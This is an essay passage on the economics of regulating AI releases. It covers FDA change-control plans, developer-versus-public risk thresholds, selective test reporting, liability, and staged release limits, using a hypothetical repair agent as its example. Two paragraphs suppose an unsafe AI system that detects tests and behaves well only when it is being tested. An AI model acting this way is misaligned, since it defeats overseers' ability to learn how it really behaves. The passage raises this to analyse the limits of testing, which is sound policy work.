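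That margin is generous for a test that already misses more than half of the cases. The company compared every version with the one the FDA originally authorised. If each version only had to match the one before it, the software could get slightly worse with every update and still pass. But if a company tries many versions on the same patients, one may pass by luck. The FDA could ask for tests on new patients after a certain number of updates, or have someone outside the company keep the test data.

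Under these plans, the FDA decides in advance what counts as an acceptable update, and the company then judges whether its new version qualifies. This combines regulatory approval with self-certification. The company no longer has to wait for the FDA to review each update, but the FDA depends on the company to run the tests honestly. Some of the researchers who reported the results worked for the company that makes Fibresolve.

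Only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had such a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, and 15 of those were in radiology. The plans may suit imaging software well because it often performs a narrow task whose results can be checked against a diagnosis.

Mender, the software-repair agent, could have a similar plan for routine retraining. A regulator might let the developer release any retrained version that breaks no more code than the original on a fresh set of repairs. The plan should not cover a move to unattended operation, because that decision depends on more than repair quality. A useful plan would also be hard to write for a new general-purpose model, since its developer may not know which abilities training will produce.

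## Economic models of who should hold the decision

A developer and a regulator can agree on how likely a system is to be unsafe and still disagree about whether to release it, because they stand to gain and lose different amounts. Economists who study approval start from this disagreement, then account for what each side knows, what tests cost and who pays for accidents.

### When release is worthwhile

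Suppose that a system brings a benefit V if it is safe and does harm H if it is not, and that holding it back brings neither. If p is the chance that the system is unsafe, release is worthwhile on average when

(1 − p) × V > p × H, or equivalently p < V ÷ (V + H).

Take an invented system with V = 1 and H = 19. The public's limit is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. A developer that gains just as much but bears only a tenth of the harm has a limit of 1 ÷ 2.9, or about 34%. The developer doesn't need to be reckless or mistaken to want an earlier release. It simply loses less if things go wrong. (The same logic led Montazerhodjat and Lo to recommend lenient drug trials for deadly cancers and strict ones for milder diseases.)

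Suppose 200 of 1,000 such systems are unsafe, so p starts at 20%. A test catches 80% of the unsafe systems and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones.

| Evidence | Unsafe systems with it | Safe systems with it | Chance that such a system is unsafe | Public's choice | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 200 | 800 | 20% | Hold | Release |
| One pass | 40 | 720 | 5.3% | Hold | Release |
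| Two independent passes | 8 | 648 | 1.2% | Release | Release |
| At least one pass in three tries | 98 | 799 | 10.9% | Hold | Release |

When a system has passed one test, the developer favors releasing it and the public does not. Both favor release after a second pass. But the developer has no reason to run the second test, because it would release the system even if it failed. A system that passed the first test and failed the second would have about a 31% chance of being unsafe, which is still below the developer's limit. For the public, the second test turns a small average loss into a substantial gain, although it also wrongly holds back another 72 safe systems.

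The second pass is this informative only if the tests are independent, meaning that an unsafe system that passed the first is no more likely than other unsafe systems to pass the second. An unsafe system that recognises both tests and behaves well in both would break this assumption. If every unsafe system that passed once were certain to pass again, a second pass would slightly raise the chance that the system is unsafe, to about 5.8%, because the second test would fail only safe systems.

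### Showing only the good results

The last row of the table describes a developer that is allowed to test a system three times and show only a pass. Almost half of the unsafe systems would pass at least once. A regulator that thought the system had been tested only once would put the risk that it is unsafe at 5.3%, when the actual risk was 10.9%. If the developer had to show all three results, and these were one pass and two failures, the risk would be 78%.

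A regulator therefore needs to know how many tests the developer ran, and under some conditions this is nearly enough. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, point out that a company gains nothing by seeing its results in private if it can prove what it found and the evaluator knows how long the research lasted. The evaluator can then treat any missing result as bad.

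Tests of an AI system are harder to count than drug trials. A drug company can't easily hide a trial with 3,000 patients, but a developer can run an automated test hundreds of times in a night, on slightly different versions of a system. Requiring developers to register important tests in advance would help, as would protected logs of every run.

Relying on regulators' suspicion instead would be risky. In a laboratory experiment, *Persuasion Bias in Science*, some participants played researchers who could use private information to pick a favourable sample and win an evaluator's approval. The researchers always benefited from this ability. The evaluators' behaviour differed significantly from what theory predicted, so a real regulator might also fail to discount selective evidence by the right amount.

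### Who controls the testing

Even if a company reports every result honestly, it matters who decides when testing ends. Henry and Ottaviani model a company that pays for research and an evaluator, both of whom see the results as they gradually arrive. The company earns the same from approval whether the product is good or bad. The evaluator gains from a good product and loses from a bad one, and nobody can reverse an approval.

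They compare three arrangements, which differ in what the evaluator can do.

| Arrangement | Evaluator's power | False approvals | False holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant control | Accept or refuse a single, final application | Most | Fewest |
| Standard set in advance | Announce the required level of proof before research starts | In between | In between |
| Open-ended review | Refuse and wait for more evidence | Fewest | Most |

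Under applicant control, unlike self-certification, the evaluator can still refuse. But the company will stop testing as soon as it has just enough evidence to get approval. In the invented example, it would apply when the risk fell to 5%, where the expected benefit and the expected harm are both 0.95, so the approved systems would on average bring the public no net benefit. If testing were free and instant, the company could get every safe system approved, along with about a fifth of the unsafe ones.

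Under open-ended review, the evaluator keeps asking for more evidence because the company pays for it. The company expects this and gives up sooner on products that look doubtful, some of which are good. If the evaluator instead commits in advance to a slightly lower standard, the company keeps testing for longer, and both sides are always at least as well off as under open-ended review. The US government's review of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 looked more like open-ended review, since officials had published no standard for OpenAI to aim for.

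A standard set in advance is better than applicant control if testing is cheap and waiting does little harm, and in the extreme case it eliminates both kinds of error. If testing is expensive or waiting is harmful, Henry and Ottaviani find that applicant control is better for society as a whole. A strict standard then makes companies abandon too many good products. The evaluator also demands too much proof, because it ignores the cost of the research and the company's profit.

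This argument for letting companies decide is weaker than it first appears because it assumes an evaluator who cares only about users. A regulator that also weighed the company's costs and profits, and could commit to a standard, would do at least as well by keeping the decision, since it could announce the more lenient standard itself. Henry and Ottaviani also find that such a regulator should sometimes set a stricter standard, to discourage companies from running expensive trials of unpromising drugs.

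In the early days of drug regulation, the evaluators were doctors and patients, who suffered if a drug was bad. But the buyer of an AI system with dangerous hacking skills is usually not the victim, so customers can't serve as its evaluators. Applicant control would therefore still need a public body to accept or refuse the application.

Of these assumptions, the one least likely to hold for AI is that more testing always brings everyone closer to the truth. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a bad product keeps producing bad results on average, so a long enough study will expose it. But an AI system that behaves well whenever it detects a test could produce good results indefinitely. A regulator that demanded more of the same tests would become more confident in the system without learning how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test.

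### Applicants who know more than the regulator

Henry and Ottaviani's company starts out knowing no more than the evaluator, but in Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), the company privately knows whether its product looks strong or weak before any testing. The company can run up to two experiments, whose results are public, and then apply for approval or give up. The regulator has a higher standard than the company and can veto the product.

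Suppose the first experiment succeeds. The regulator now wants to approve only strong products but can't tell them from weak ones. If it approved every such application, companies with weak products would apply too. If it refused them all, it would lose the strong products. In some cases its best policy is to refuse just often enough that a company with a weak product gains nothing by applying early. It will then approve some weak products and refuse some strong ones. If it knew what the company knew and could run its own experiments, it would avoid both errors, judged by the evidence available at the time.

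A veto is still valuable to the regulator. In Carpenter and Ting's model, the average product is not good enough to approve before testing, but the regulator can pick out better ones because companies with poor results don't apply. This favours requiring the regulator's approval rather than letting everything through, though Carpenter and Ting didn't compare a veto with other arrangements. The model also suggests that a regulator would benefit from the kind of inside access METR has at Anthropic, because companies' private knowledge causes both errors.

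The cost of testing affects how far the regulator can trust an application. If testing is expensive and a company applies after little of it, the regulator may suspect that the company is avoiding a test it would fail. The regulator therefore refuses more often and makes fewer false approvals. If a company has kept paying for expensive tests over a long period, the regulator takes this as a sign that the company is confident in its product and approves more often, including some bad products. Large companies can usually test more cheaply, so Carpenter and Ting predicted that, among large companies, greater size would go with more false approvals after short development and fewer after long development.

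They tested this on FDA drug approvals. One measure of a false approval was whether a rich country later withdrew the drug, which happened to 6.1% of 1,071 drugs. Among drugs that experienced companies had spent a long time developing, withdrawals were about nine percentage points less common when the company's experience was one standard deviation greater. The evidence for the opposite pattern after short development was mixed, and one of the samples contained only 18 drugs. A foreign withdrawal is only a rough sign that the FDA made a mistake.

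Leading AI developers are large and often release a system after little testing. Carpenter and Ting would expect a regulator to trust large companies too much in this situation, but this is also where their evidence is weakest.

Their least safe assumption for AI is that an approval is an error only if it falls short of the regulator's own standard. They leave open whether that standard is good for the public. When China's internet regulator refuses a harmless chatbot because of its political answers, this method would count the refusal as correct. A veto that improves decisions under an honest regulator could make them worse under one that wants to punish a developer or protect a government.

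### Making developers pay for harm

If a developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, its limit in the invented example would fall from 34% to 5%, the same as the public's, so nobody would need to approve its releases. Courts impose this liability after the harm has happened.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell compared holding companies liable after an accident with regulating them beforehand. Liability works better when companies know more about the risks than officials do, because it leaves the decision to the company. It is also cheaper to run, since courts only have to deal with accidents that happen. Regulation works better when companies can't pay for the worst accidents, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

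In the invented example, the developer's limit would rise from 5% to 25% if it could pay for only 3 of the 19 units of harm. The limit would rise to about 9.5% if the developer could pay in full but had only an even chance of facing a successful claim. Both problems are serious for AI because a catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns, and the victims of a cyber attack may never learn which AI system the attacker used.

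Shavell favoured combining liability with regulation. In a companion paper from the same year, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, he showed that the regulatory standard can then be lower than if regulation worked alone, because the threat of lawsuits leads the companies with the riskiest activities to do more than the minimum. This works only if approval doesn't protect a company in court. Rogers found that medical device manufacturers seem to have become more careful after losing such protection. Of the conditions for relying on liability, the least safe to assume for AI is that developers can pay for the harm they cause. Liability therefore seems better suited to ordinary accidents, such as Mender breaking a customer's booking system, than to catastrophes.

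### Approval, testing and liability for AI

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, compared approval, compulsory testing and liability in an economic model built for AI. A developer chooses how novel to make its system. A more novel system is more useful, but its harms are less certain. The harm falls on everyone, while the developer considers only its own share. The developer can first try the system on a small group, which reveals the harm, and then either release it to everyone or withdraw it.

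Guerreiro and colleagues found that requiring regulatory approval doesn't fully prevent developers from building systems that are riskier than society would want. A regulator can refuse a finished system whose harms turn out to be too great, but by then the developer has already chosen what to build. Even among systems the regulator would approve, the developer chooses one that is too risky because it ignores most of the harm.

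Full liability solves the problem without approval, because the developer then faces all the costs of what it builds. If its liability is instead capped at what it earned from the system, the developer still makes the right decision about release once a test has revealed the harm, because it gains nothing from selling a system if damages would consume all the revenue. Before the test, however, it can keep the gains from a lucky result while others bear part of the loss from a bad one, so it builds systems that are too risky and tests too few of them.

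In 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues proposed combining liability with mandatory testing. The developer would then make the right choices, even with limited liability, whenever testing was worthwhile for society. The main drawback is that familiar, low-risk systems would have to undergo unnecessary tests. The loss would be small if testing took up little of the system's useful life.

This solution works only if the developer can stop the harm. If a trial of Mender shows that it breaks too much code, its developer can end the trial and repair the damage. But a developer can't withdraw published weights, and a system that helps someone make a biological weapon could do irreversible harm during the trial. The trial would also have to reveal the whole problem, and a trial with a few cooperative customers might not.

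Guerreiro and colleagues later changed their conclusion. In a March 2025 version of the paper and again in the May 2026 version, they argue that taxes equal to the harm fail because developers and regulators have different beliefs about the risks, and the regulator can't observe what a developer expects. In the invented example, a developer that sincerely put the risk at 2% would release the system untested even if it had to pay for all the harm. If the true risk was 20%, the public would lose three units on average. A regulator could charge overconfident developers more, but it would first have to identify them.

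Their new proposal has two decisions. The first is whether a system can go straight to release or must start in a "sandbox", a restricted trial. The second is whether to release the system publicly or withdraw it, based on evidence from the trial. This proposal relies much more on controlling releases than the 2023 version, where developers didn't need approval. It also makes the regulator's judgement more important. If the developer in the example was right about the 2%, a sandbox would only delay a system that was ready.

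### Limiting release while the risks are uncertain

A regulator may not know what a developer could learn from further work, or how quickly. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, looked for the policy that best protects the public in the worst case. In their model, a developer expands a technology in irreversible steps, such as building a larger system or releasing it more widely, and privately learns about its dangers along the way. The developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would with the same information.

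The best policy they found combines a fixed fee with a hard limit. The developer pays the fee to take part and can then expand as it likes, at no extra charge, until it reaches the limit, where it must stop. The developer is more eager to expand than the regulator, so any discovery that makes it want to stop would make the regulator want to stop too. The policy does not charge for each step because that could make the developer stop when the public would benefit from further expansion.

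The hard limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism", which is confidence high enough for the developer to continue but too low for the regulator. In the invented example, this covers any risk between 5% and 34%. The danger is greatest when accidents are rare and extreme, because every month without a disaster makes the developer a little more confident, even if the technology is unsafe. In such cases, the public's losses could grow without bound if there is no regulation or only a tax that rises steadily with each step, but a tax that rises steeply enough would work much like a limit.

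The limit will also sometimes stop a developer that has strong private evidence that going further is safe, even though the public would gain if it continued. The regulator can't take the developer's word, because a developer that was only slightly optimistic would say the same thing. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore let the limit move only when the regulator's own beliefs change. The regulator raises the limit if it learns that the technology is safer than it thought, and lowers it if it becomes more worried.

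For Mender, such a limit might allow repairs at up to ten companies, with the customer approving each change. The developer could release new versions to those companies without permission. To add customers or remove the approvals, it would need permission from the regulator, which would decide using evidence it had gathered or checked itself. This combines self-certification within a stage with regulator gating between stages. It suits steps that are hard to reverse, such as publishing weights, because Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that no step can be reversed.

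They considered whether liability could replace the limit and concluded that it would reduce the problem without removing it, since a developer's ability to pay is limited and some harms emerge only in the distant future. But their policy assumes that the regulator serves the public, which may be its least safe assumption for AI. The regulator sets the limit according to its own beliefs and aims. If it lacks experts, the limit will stay the same while the evidence improves, and if it favours one company, it can raise that company's limit and leave the others alone.
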